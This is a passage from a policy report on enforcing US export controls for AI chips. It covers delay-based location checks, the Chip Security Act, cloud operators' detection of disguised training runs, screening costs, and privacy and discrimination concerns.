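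The measuring server has to be near the declared site. A chip in Singapore takes well over 100 milliseconds to respond to a server in California, which is long enough that the chip could instead be in China. Sites near the Chinese border require especially fast responses. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a server there could rule out a location across the border only if the round trip took about 1.3 milliseconds or less.

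Voltgrid News, citing Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that timing a signal's round trip can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That distance corresponds to a round trip of about 0.3 milliseconds. This is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not two data centers in the same business park.

### Why the answer has to come from the chip

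The test fails if another computer can answer in place of the chip. Suppose an operator sends its chips to Shenzhen but leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore. If the test accepts an answer from any software that has the chip's serial number, the Singapore computer can reply within a millisecond. If the answer requires the chip's private key, the computer has to forward the request to Shenzhen and wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply.

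Producing a signature also takes time, and 20 milliseconds of signing would add 2,000 kilometers to the maximum distance. One remedy is for the server and the chip to agree on a temporary secret beforehand. The server then times a very short calculation that uses the secret, and the chip signs a record of the exchange afterward.

### Whether Nvidia's tool uses delay

Fleet Intelligence probably uses signal delay to locate chips, but Nvidia has not clearly confirmed this. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, describes software that estimates a chip's location from the timing of communication between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers. Nvidia had demonstrated the feature only in private at that point, and its spokesperson spoke of monitoring "health, integrity, and inventory". The Decoder gives a similar account and compares the expected accuracy with that of other internet-based location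 services. A December 2026 EconoTimes article on the new requirement also lists communications delay among the measurements.

However, neither Nvidia's product description nor its user guide mentions a delay test. Nvidia now promotes the tool as a way to verify location, which makes the press reports more plausible. But the dashboard would also show a location if the operator chose the compute zone, and that location would be weak evidence in an audit. BIS needs to know which method produced a location, where the measuring servers were, and whether the chip itself had to respond.

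### What a location check cannot show

Neither a location check nor a count of the hardware can show who is renting the chips. The chips in a Malaysian data center would all pass a location check even if a Chinese developer rented every one, so the operator still has to screen its customers.

Location checks also wouldn't detect a sale of the data center if the machines stayed in place, and they can't show what a tenant is computing. Finding that out requires measuring how the chips are used.

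The check is most useful against physical smuggling, but even then it only gives a warning. Nvidia may notice a day later that a chip has stopped reporting, but the server could already be in transit. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia could not use the software to switch off chips found in China. Nvidia could refuse to sell the operator any more chips, and the records might help investigators work out how the chips got there.

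### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require a check of this kind for exported AI chips from every maker, including AMD. A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Their version required chipmakers, before exporting a chip, to build in technology that can verify its location.

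The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department more choice. Exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists site inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as options. Commerce could therefore comply by requiring "periodic on-site audits" instead of location software. It would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which Rehman considers far too long. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether a chip had gone to a prohibited destination, but only as far as practicable and with techniques already feasible when the law took effect.

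The act was not yet law on December 8, 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the House had included the act in the annual defense bill and that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill the same day. If the bill became law in December with the March deadline unchanged, Commerce would have until December 2027 to act.

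### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act and a former physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could implement tracking. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

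Supporters also point to working prototypes. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, lists delay-based checks on H100s among the most promising solutions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, also cites H100 prototypes. It objects to the trade groups' demand that companies validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before any requirement takes effect, because nobody can do that without deploying it.

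Nvidia has announced that it will require location checks from its own customers, which makes it hard to argue that such checks are infeasible. A fairer criticism is that they are untested. A prototype shows that a chip can answer in time when its operator cooperates, but a smuggler will try to disable the software, imitate the chip or keep it offline. Commerce could hire security researchers to try these attacks on a few hundred chips before extending the requirement to the rest.

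### Hidden controls and security holes

Some critics fear that a chip able to report its location could also contain a "kill switch" that lets someone disable it remotely, or a "backdoor" that gives someone secret access. This concern stems partly from Foster's original plan. Before the act was introduced, he told Reuters he wanted rules to track chips and to stop them from starting up if they weren't properly licensed. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in chips made for the Chinese market.

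Nvidia replied the following month that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The company argued that such features would give hackers a way in and that no secret backdoor is good.

That is a strong argument against a hidden off switch, which a hacker could use to shut down hospitals and banks, but a weaker one against a location check that customers know about and can inspect. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft act did not require kill switches, and it prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. It also postponed more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after further study.

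When Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, it answered similar concerns by stressing that the service was optional, could only read data and had public code. The service will no longer be optional for neoclouds outside the United States. The other two assurances still matter, but they don't remove every risk. An operator needs administrator rights to install the agent, so a malicious update could do far more than read data. Customers can look for such changes in the public code if they check each new version before installing it. They can't inspect the cloud service in the same way, and its records of where thousands of AI chips are would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services.

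## Detecting unusual computing use

Chips that pass every location check may still be used by a company that export controls would have barred from buying them. The data center operator has the best chance of noticing, because it assigns the chips to customers, meters their use and sends the bills. It can do all this without reading any customer's data.

An operator applies the November 2026 threshold mainly by counting chips, whether its tenants train AI models or run finished ones. But how a tenant uses its chips can reveal that several accounts belong to one customer, or that a tenant relying on the exemption for recommender systems is training a language model.

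### What an operator can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that cloud companies help regulate AI by securing customers' models, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules. The paper is mainly about the safety of the largest AI models, but its inventory of what cloud companies know is just as useful for export controls. It draws on the companies' privacy policies and on interviews with six of them between October 2023 and February 2024.

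| Data | What it can reveal | Do cloud companies collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, network addresses, login times | Who may be behind the account | Yes | Often |
| Chips reserved and hours used | The largest job the customer could have run | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Whether the chips are working together, and in what rhythm | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
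| Load on each chip and its memory | The type of work | Some do | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and model settings | Exactly what the customer is computing | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are the hardest to fake. A customer that rents 800 H100s for 30 days has 576,000 hours of chip time, about a fifth of what DeepSeek reported for training V3. At DeepSeek's efficiency, the customer could not have trained such a model in that month. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls this kind of estimate "compute accounting". It recommends tracking the rate of use as well as the total, because a customer could start training a model with one cloud company and finish with another.

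Login locations and payments are much weaker evidence, because a customer can disguise its location or pay an intermediary to hold the account. TechRadar's *Chinese firms are gaining access to top US technology and AI* describes a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, in which at least 11 Chinese organizations had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services, which they reached through local intermediaries. Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, to use servers with A100 and H100 chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that sum would rent one eight-chip server for about seven weeks, far too little use to stand out in a large cloud company's records.

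The legal test also depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where a user logs in. If an engineer at a Japanese company logs in from a hotel in Shanghai, the company is still headquartered in Japan.

### How training differs from everyday use

During training, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how to adjust the model, exchange their results and repeat the cycle many thousands of times. In a large run they do this in step, so their combined power use rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate, about once a second. Inference, which means running a finished model, is less regular because it depends on when users send requests.

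Training and inference draw power differently enough to affect how operators plan their power supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites cloud measurements in which training's simultaneous peaks left about 3% of the power capacity free for extra servers, compared with about 21% for inference. Training also tends to keep chips steadily busy and to need little internet traffic, whereas a popular chatbot exchanges data with its users all day. The number format used in the calculations doesn't reliably distinguish the two, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), because developers have trained large models with the short formats that many people associate with inference.

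Three studies tested how well software can recognize training from such signals. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, including load, memory use, power and temperature, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of language models and other programs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data center. Their program looks for the once-a-second rhythm in the power draw and follows it as it speeds up or slows down.

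All three also tested customers or operators that try to disguise training.

| Study | Main result | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy; missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work | Detected 43–87% when the evader had studied the detector and used a trick new to it |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work | Detected at least 99% for three disguises and 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
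| Kimpson and colleagues | Detected at least 96% of training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods | Missed up to 73% of five-minute periods, but caught at least 87% of runs within a day |

These results probably overstate how well an operator could do today. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded inference only during the stage when a model processes a prompt, not when it generates its answer, which takes up most of a typical chatbot's time. Their probe also covered only one chip, and fitting a probe to every chip in a data center would be a major project.

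Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and in their simulation one job received 90% of the AI power. A commercial data center may have hundreds of tenants behind the same meter. To learn which of them was training, the operator would have to meter each tenant's racks separately, taking at least two readings a second.

The chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari used would be the easiest for a cloud company to adopt, because Nvidia's chips already provide them and collecting them doesn't slow the customer's work. Their results rest on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the readings, which is reasonable if the cloud company controls the software that the customer's programs run on. But some large customers rent whole machines and install their own operating systems, and the cloud company then needs readings from its own power meters and network switches.

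The four methods of disguising training that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed it by 28% to 69%. The disguise that worked best against detection by Kimpson and colleagues varied the amount of work in each cycle, and in a small experiment it took 93% more computing to reach the same result. That nearly doubles the bill for a tenant that pays by the hour. An ordinary business wouldn't accept the extra cost, but a developer that has no other way to get advanced chips might.

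Network traffic can show which chips are working on the same job. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes a system that researchers at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong built to find faults in training jobs. The system has been in use since October 2024. It reads network switch records that show which chips sent data to which others, when, and how much, but not the data itself. It sorted 2,880 chips into 19 separate jobs using one minute of these records, and the researchers confirmed the result with the customers.

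The test took place on a training cluster, so it doesn't show how often the method would confuse training with inference. But the method could help an operator find a customer that has split its work among several accounts. If chips rented by two supposedly unrelated companies exchange data in a regular cycle, the companies are probably training a model together.

### Recognizing recommender systems

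None of these studies gives an error rate for recognizing recommender systems, which the November rule exempts. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Rahman and Tajdari's categories include language models, image recognition, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, but not recommenders. No published research supports an operator's claim that it can verify the exemption from power readings.

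Telling training from inference wouldn't show whether a customer is training a language model, because companies train recommenders too. Older recommenders spend much of their time looking up stored information about users and products, which puts an unusual load on memory. Newer ones can use the same basic design as language models, so they may look very similar to language models from outside.

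For now, the operator has to start with the customer's declaration and look for anything that contradicts it. Suppose the online retailer in the Osaka example says it uses its 300 H100s to recommend products to shoppers. The operator would expect steady traffic between those chips and the retailer's online shop, with peaks in the evening and during sales. If the chips run at full power for three weeks with almost no outside traffic, the operator should ask why. The retailer may be retraining its recommender on a year of purchases, in which case its engineers should be able to explain the schedule.

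Confidential computing might eventually provide better proof. Some processors, including the H100, have a protected area that can certify which program is running without revealing the customer's code or data to the operator. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that nobody had yet fully validated this for checking customers' work. Even if it worked, someone would still have to examine the certified program and decide whether it was a recommender.

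### A detection procedure

*Governing Through the Cloud* outlines a process in which the cloud company verifies a large customer's identity, asks what it will use the chips for, and runs software to check the answer. Staff investigate if the result is inconclusive. An operator could adapt this process to export controls as follows. The numerical settings are only illustrative.

1. Group the accounts that one company controls. Ownership records come first, followed by shared payment cards, administrators and login addresses, and regular traffic between the accounts' chips.
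2. Set a normal level for each group, such as its median daily chip-hours over the past eight weeks. For a new customer, use the forecast it gave before signing.
3. Flag any group whose use triples for three days. Separately, add up the chips available to all companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and flag the total when it reaches 80% of the legal threshold, or 606 H100s.
4. Weigh each flag against what is known about location and ownership. A jump matters more if the customer has a new payer, an unknown parent company or logins from a country it never mentioned.
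5. Send the remaining cases to a person, who looks for an explanation in the contract and then asks the customer.

The third step needs both tests because a customer can avoid the first by growing slowly. If its use grows by 5% a week, it will triple in about 23 weeks, but the normal level will rise along with it, so the software won't detect a jump. The second test, the running total, doesn't depend on how fast the customer grew. It also includes chips that the customer has reserved but hardly uses, which a test based on activity would miss.

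The first and hardest step is recognizing when several accounts belong to one customer. Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to be responsible for this, and thought that most already tried to do it to enforce their terms of service. They also suggested that companies share information about customers who split their purchases among several providers.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three ways a developer could hide a large training run. The developer can train a model in stages, moving the half-finished version from one account to the next, or use several accounts at once and combine their results periodically. It can also make training look like another kind of computing. Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could detect all three by adding up usage across accounts and reporting large jobs to each other or to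 a central body, with codes in place of customers' names.

Their conclusion rests on stated assumptions rather than a trial. One is that fewer than ten cloud companies can train the most advanced models. That may be true of the very largest runs, but many neoclouds could supply 757 H100s, the most that fit under the November threshold, and they have no general system for comparing records.

### When an honest customer looks suspicious

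A jump in computing use often has an ordinary cause. In the invented example below, three customers each go from 40 H100s to 400 within a week.

| | Game company launching a chatbot | Research firm with a new contract | Front for a developer in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | Follows the players' day | Steady, with a training rhythm | Steady, with a training rhythm |
| Internet traffic | Heavy, from many users | Light | Light |
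| Logins | Seoul | Warsaw | Singapore |
| Who pays | The customer | The customer | A company that isn't named in the contract |
| Explanation | A product anyone can try | A contract with a client who confirms it | The client's name is "confidential" |

A test for jumps in computing use flags the game company, the research firm, and the front company. Power and traffic readings show that the game company isn't training models, but they can't be used to tell the research firm from the front, because both are. These two differ in who is paying and whether the client exists. If the front paid its own bills and produced a forged contract, the operator would have to contact the supposed client directly.

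The front company's 400 chips are only about half the legal threshold by themselves, and the operator can include them in its total only if it knows they serve a Chinese company.

### Why most alarms are false

Because prohibited users are rare, even an accurate test will mostly flag innocent customers. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to users it may not serve. Its test catches 90% of those users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (These numbers are invented.)

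true alarms = 50 × 0.90 = 45

false alarms = 99,950 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are right = 45 ÷ 1,045 ≈ 4%

Staff would investigate about 22 innocent customers for every prohibited one. A second check can greatly improve this ratio if it is independent, meaning that whatever caused the first false alarm doesn't make a second one more likely. Suppose the company then checks who owns each flagged customer, and this check catches 90% of the prohibited customers and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

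| | Prohibited users flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage test alone | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| With an independent ownership check | About 40 | 50 | 45% |
| With a second usage test that is wrong about half of the same customers | About 40 | 500 | 7% |

In the last row, the checks have the same weakness. A product launch raises chip use, power use and network traffic together, so testing one adds little to testing another. Adding the second check also makes the company miss about ten prohibited users instead of five.

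The company could also apply the test to fewer accounts. If 2,000 of the 100,000 accounts rent large numbers of chips, and 40 of the 50 prohibited users are among them, the same test produces 36 true alarms and about 20 false ones, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms are correct. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends this kind of filter because most customers could not train a large model with what they rent. The ten prohibited users with small accounts would not be tested, although the company could still find some of them through ownership checks.

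When Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labeled a run as training, it was right 97.4% of the time, but about three-fifths of their runs were training. If only 5% of a cloud company's work were training, the same error rates would make the label right about 63% of the time. Most of the customers it correctly identified would also be training models legally.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an error rate of 1% per period would produce about three false alarms a day at a data center that was doing nothing wrong. Kimpson and colleagues solved much of this problem by raising an alarm only when evidence accumulated over many periods. Their method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without the large training job. But accumulating evidence doesn't help with work that has a regular rhythm all day, such as running a finished model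 over millions of stored documents, which the method would keep mistaking for training.

*Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could lead a company to report an innocent customer to a regulator. An alarm from usage data is enough reason to question a customer, but not enough by itself to close an account.

### What vendors say they do

No cloud company or chipmaker appears to have publicly described a system that flags jumps in computing use by country. Some may have one and keep it private, since disclosing what triggers an alarm would help customers avoid setting it off. Outsiders have no evidence to judge how common such systems are or how well they work.

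Vendors already collect much of the necessary data for other purposes. They meter chip use for billing, look for fraud, and monitor for faults with tools such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. To use these tools for screening, vendors would have to connect them to ownership records, which a different department usually keeps.

Public statements about misuse have tended to concern contracts rather than detection. When Reuters found that Amazon's cloud business had promoted Anthropic's Claude models in Chinese-language marketing, Amazon answered that customers had to accept Anthropic's license terms (SiliconANGLE, August 2024). Such terms give a company grounds to cut off customers that break them but don't help it detect violations.

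The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June 2026 that cloud companies had no binding duty to verify their customers and described their knowledge of them as "informal awareness". The November rule has since introduced a duty of due diligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule mentions checks on customers and their owners, but not monitoring of how customers use the chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider screening by location and network address, and to keep logs of who used their systems, when and from where, but this advice doesn't show how many operators follow it.

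Heim and Egan's GovAI paper *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* contains the closest proposal to monitoring by country. It suggests that the Commerce Department work with cloud companies to collect figures twice a year on how much computing power customers in each region have contracted. A sudden rise could reveal that developers were dividing large jobs into small ones, or moving routine work abroad to free their own chips for training. But a Shenzhen company that signed its contract through a Singapore subsidiary would be counted under Singapore. The figures would be more useful for export controls if companies sorted them by the headquarters of each customer's ultimate parent.

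## What screening costs firms and reveals about customers

Every check on a customer takes staff time and leaves information about the customer in another company's files, and sometimes in the government's. The government has usually estimated the cost as small, while the companies doing the checks say it is much larger.

### The official estimates

BIS expected its January 2026 rule on chips for China to produce 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. The same Federal Register notice lists 29.7 minutes as the normal time for BIS's application form, and at that rate 100 applications would take nearly 50 hours. Even half an hour seems too short for the work the rule requires. The exporter has to obtain the buyer's screening procedures and a list of its remote users, count the chips shipped to American customers, and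 show that the sale won't delay American orders.

BIS can't defend the figure as covering only the time to fill in the form. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires these estimates, also counts the time people spend finding and reviewing the information. BIS allowed much more time in another rule that year. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), it expected 20 more approved chip designers to mean 385 more hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours each. (That rule also moved the designers' application deadline from April 13 to December 31, 2026, so the April cutoff for authorized designers never took effect.)

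Even a realistic paperwork figure would leave out most of the cost, including the laboratory's fees, the buyer's spending on screening its tenants, income lost while waiting for a license, and sales that never happen. BIS also didn't analyze the effect on small businesses. The law requires that analysis only when an agency must first propose a rule for public comment, and export control rules are exempt from that step.

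### What firms report

The Commerce Department published a much fuller analysis in the Federal Register (2024) when it proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers. It estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide partly because Commerce didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. It assumed that each check would take 20 minutes and cost about $39, so a company with 1,000 new accounts a year would spend about $39,000 on checks.

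The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, called these figures unrealistic. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up the checks. The coalition also cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each know-your-customer review, which took 31 to 210 days.

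Both figures come from parties with an interest in high numbers. The coalition opposed the rule, and Fenergo, the company that surveyed the banks, sells KYC software. A bank's review of a corporate client also goes much deeper than confirming the name of someone who wants to host a website. But it is similar to tracing the owners of a company that wants 500 AI chips, and for that customer $500 is more believable than $39.

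Ownership checks are especially expensive because few customers expect them. According to the coalition, cloud companies rarely ask who owns a customer, and many customers consider the answer commercially sensitive. Resellers have another reason to resist, because a supplier that knows their customers' names could approach those customers directly. The coalition also warned that companies would staff identity checks with people from the teams that look for misuse on their networks.

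Set-up costs weigh most heavily on small operators. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, an operator that keeps 100 H100s fully rented earns about $2.6 million a year, so spending $1 million on screening would take 38% of a year's revenue. An operator with 10,000 chips would spend less than 0.4%. The $1 million estimate is for companies that sign up customers online. A neocloud with a dozen tenants could manage with much simpler software, but it would still need a lawyer, an ownership database and someone to keep the records. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) described KYC requirements as burdensome "especially to small businesses".

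Unclear rules add to legal costs. After the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, companies couldn't be sure which older requirements still applied. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes BIS guidance of May 31, 2026, which confirmed that the 2023 headquarters test had remained in force throughout. A large chipmaker has export lawyers on staff to deal with a year of uncertainty, but a small reseller has to hire one, guess, or turn the customer away.

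### Delays and lost sales

Delay can cost far more than paperwork. Agencies normally have 90 days to decide a license application or refer it to the president, not counting time spent on some checks abroad. If an operator has 1,000 H100s on order and tenants waiting to rent them at $3 an hour each, it loses about $6.5 million in rental income over a 90-day wait. It may also be paying for an empty data hall, staff and a power contract.

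Richard Rudometkin is vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts, the American server company with a hub in Malaysia. Less than two weeks after the November 2026 rule took effect, he told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background and KYC checks now had to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance". He called the process time-consuming and worried about "vilifying an entire region". But he thought more safeguards would help "weed out the bad players", and said he was "all for it" if the rule helped get products to the right people. He didn't yet know whether the rule would reduce his business or only slow it down.

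The company's American headquarters doesn't help its Malaysian customers, because the exclusion from the new license requirement depends on where the recipient or end user is headquartered, as Morrison Foerster explains. The rule therefore gives large American cloud companies an advantage over the local operators that such sellers supply.

Southeast Asia's possible losses are large. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and that analysts warn closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth. Singapore's government was still studying the rule when it came out. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, suggests that the crackdown could end the region's data center boom. These are only warnings, and the outcome depends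 mainly on how quickly BIS grants licenses.

In April 2025, American chip companies raised broader objections to the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing. Their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), argued that the rule covered so many products that it would make the United States look like an unreliable supplier and push customers toward foreign chips and cloud services. It said Alibaba and Huawei were already expanding in emerging markets. It also objected that the extra monitoring and record-keeping conflicted with President Trump's order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and doubted that BIS had the resources to run the system.

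The association complained most specifically about the limits on each country's computing power. Most countries outside a small group of allies would each have had the same cap of 790 million TPP, whether as large as India or as small as Luxembourg. That is about 50,000 H100s, or fewer than 20,000 of the newer GB200 chips. One large cloud company could have used up a country's whole allowance, leaving nothing for smaller competitors. Companies would also have had an incentive to apply early for more chips than they needed.

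BIS never enforced those caps, and the November rule removed most of the system around them but kept an exception that lets companies ship chips among their own sites for development, production and storage. The association had complained that this exception required records of transfers between sister companies and didn't cover repairs. If the terms are unchanged, those complaints still apply. Worldwide licensing could also return. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Commerce dropped a draft of such a rule that an official called preliminary.

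The government argues that these costs are justified because each unscreened sale could undo the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to promote American technology for legitimate business while preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around shipment restrictions. While advanced chips are scarce, a vendor that loses one sale can often find another buyer, so the refused customer bears most of the loss. The association's warning will be more persuasive if foreign chips become good and plentiful enough for refused customers to switch.

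### Who receives customers' information

The 2024 cloud proposal would have led to the largest collections of personal data, but it never took effect. Chip screening already spreads several other kinds of information among companies and agencies.

| Information | Who receives it | How long they keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity papers | The seller or cloud company, and any firm it hires to check them | Mostly up to the company |
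| Ownership records | The seller, and BIS if someone applies for a license | Five years for records of an export |
| Names of remote users of chips bound for China or Macau | The buyer, the exporter and BIS | Five years for the exporter; the January rule sets no limit for BIS |
| Fleet Intelligence telemetry | The operator and Nvidia | 365 days by default |

A tenant may never learn that BIS has its name. The January rule requires the exporter to get the list from the data center or another party to the sale, but it doesn't require anyone to inform the people and companies on it. The Export Control Reform Act generally keeps license applications out of public view, which protects the tenant from its competitors, but the Defense, Energy and State departments can see the information because they help review applications.

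### Objections to identity checks

Cloud companies and civil liberties groups raised their privacy objections mainly in response to the 2024 proposal, which was primarily meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. Some of the objections therefore apply only partly to chip screening.

Vendors can't identify foreign customers without checking everyone, so American customers have to prove that they are American. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that even people starting a blog would have to show identification. It also thought the definition of a cloud service might cover virtual private networks, which people under repressive governments use to hide what they read. Some of these users would stop using the services, give false names or switch to foreign providers.

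The risk to dissidents is a strong objection to identity checks on every internet service, but a weak one to checks on companies that rent hundreds of AI chips, because a dissident doesn't need that much computing power to publish a blog. For export controls, the seller mostly needs to know where a company is headquartered and who owns it, and it can skip these checks for customers of ordinary web hosting.

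The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, supported the proposal's aim but objected to requiring companies to keep records on former customers for two years. It called this disproportionate to the risk of abuse because the rule would apply to every foreign customer. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* adds that such collections would attract hackers and government demands for the data.

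Investigators need some records for a long time. Cadence's illegal exports began in 2015, and the company didn't settle the case until 2025. Messages in which employees discussed the customer's real name were important evidence, and they could have been deleted under a two-year retention limit. That is a reason to keep contracts, correspondence and notes of who approved a sale, but not a copy of every customer's passport.

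The Center for Democracy & Technology also argued that the proposed reports on AI training would violate the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars companies that offer computing or storage to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Commerce wanted cloud companies to report the records routinely, before anyone was under investigation. The security argument for routine reports is that officials can't subpoena records on a customer they have never heard of. An agency can't override a statute with a rule, but Congress could create an exception for large AI training runs.

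An American cloud company might face the same legal question if it named its tenants in an application under the November rule. The simplest solution would be to get the tenants' consent, which the act accepts as a basis for disclosure. Asking for consent would notify tenants of the disclosure, though those that can't get chips without consenting have little real choice.

Other critics doubted that the checks would work. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security concluded in 2023 that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology think tank that shared the proposal's goal, makes the same criticism. The criticism is persuasive for hacking, because a hacker can rent a cheap server for a day with a stolen card. But a developer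 that wants 1,000 chips for three months has to pay millions of dollars and negotiate a contract. That gives the seller many more facts to check, though a well-prepared front company could still pass.

### Foreign data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as they need it. The Center for Democracy & Technology saw a conflict with Commerce's two-year requirement, because the GDPR often makes companies delete data they aren't using. An American rule doesn't by itself satisfy the GDPR, which accepts a legal duty as grounds for using personal data only if the duty comes from EU or member state law. A company would usually have to show instead that its legitimate interest in the data outweighs the individual's interest in privacy.

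A seller of AI chips can probably make that argument for a short list of a customer's directors and main owners. The GDPR protects people, so it doesn't restrict information such as a company's name, headquarters or number of rented chips. A seller can therefore avoid much of the conflict by asking for the total computing power used by Chinese-owned companies, and for individuals' names only when something looks wrong.

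China's law is harder to reconcile with American screening. Under its 2021 Data Security Law, organizations may not give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without the government's approval. BIS investigates violations as well as issuing licenses, so it might count as a law enforcement agency, and a data center in Shanghai can't be sure it may give BIS its tenants' names. The American answer is that nobody has to apply for a license, and that BIS can't judge the risk of a sale without knowing who will use the chips. The data center may then have to choose between getting the chips and complying with Chinese law.

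### Headquarters and nationality

A headquarters test can also seem to punish people for their nationality. It applies equally to a military supplier and an online shop, so a Chinese entrepreneur with an ordinary business in Hangzhou faces restrictions that a competitor in Nagoya doesn't, whatever either plans to do with the chips.

The legal test depends on where a company is headquartered, not on the nationality of its people. A company run from Shanghai counts as Chinese even if its founder is American, and a Norwegian company can employ a Chinese engineer without counting as Chinese. Headquarters matter for security because China's government has power over the companies based there. Its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations to assist state intelligence work, so even an honest company might not be able to refuse. Sellers can also verify a company's headquarters more easily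 than its intentions. The exemption for recommender systems and the possibility of a license spare some harmless businesses, but those businesses still bear the cost of proving that they qualify.

The greater danger of discrimination comes from companies that apply the rules carelessly. A hurried sales team may treat a Chinese surname as a red flag, though a surname isn't evidence of where a company is run. In a hiring case, General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export control checks had discriminated against workers who weren't US citizens. Some sellers reportedly refuse to supply any neocloud with Chinese customers, which also goes further than the law requires. A seller can reduce the risk by recording evidence about the customer's company, such as its parent's address, and telling staff not to draw conclusions from names or birthplaces.

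### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

A 2025 dispute over surveillance, not export controls, tested how much a cloud company can learn about a customer without reading the customer's files. On August 6, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would review the allegations with help from an independent technical consultant. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using Azure for mass surveillance of civilians.

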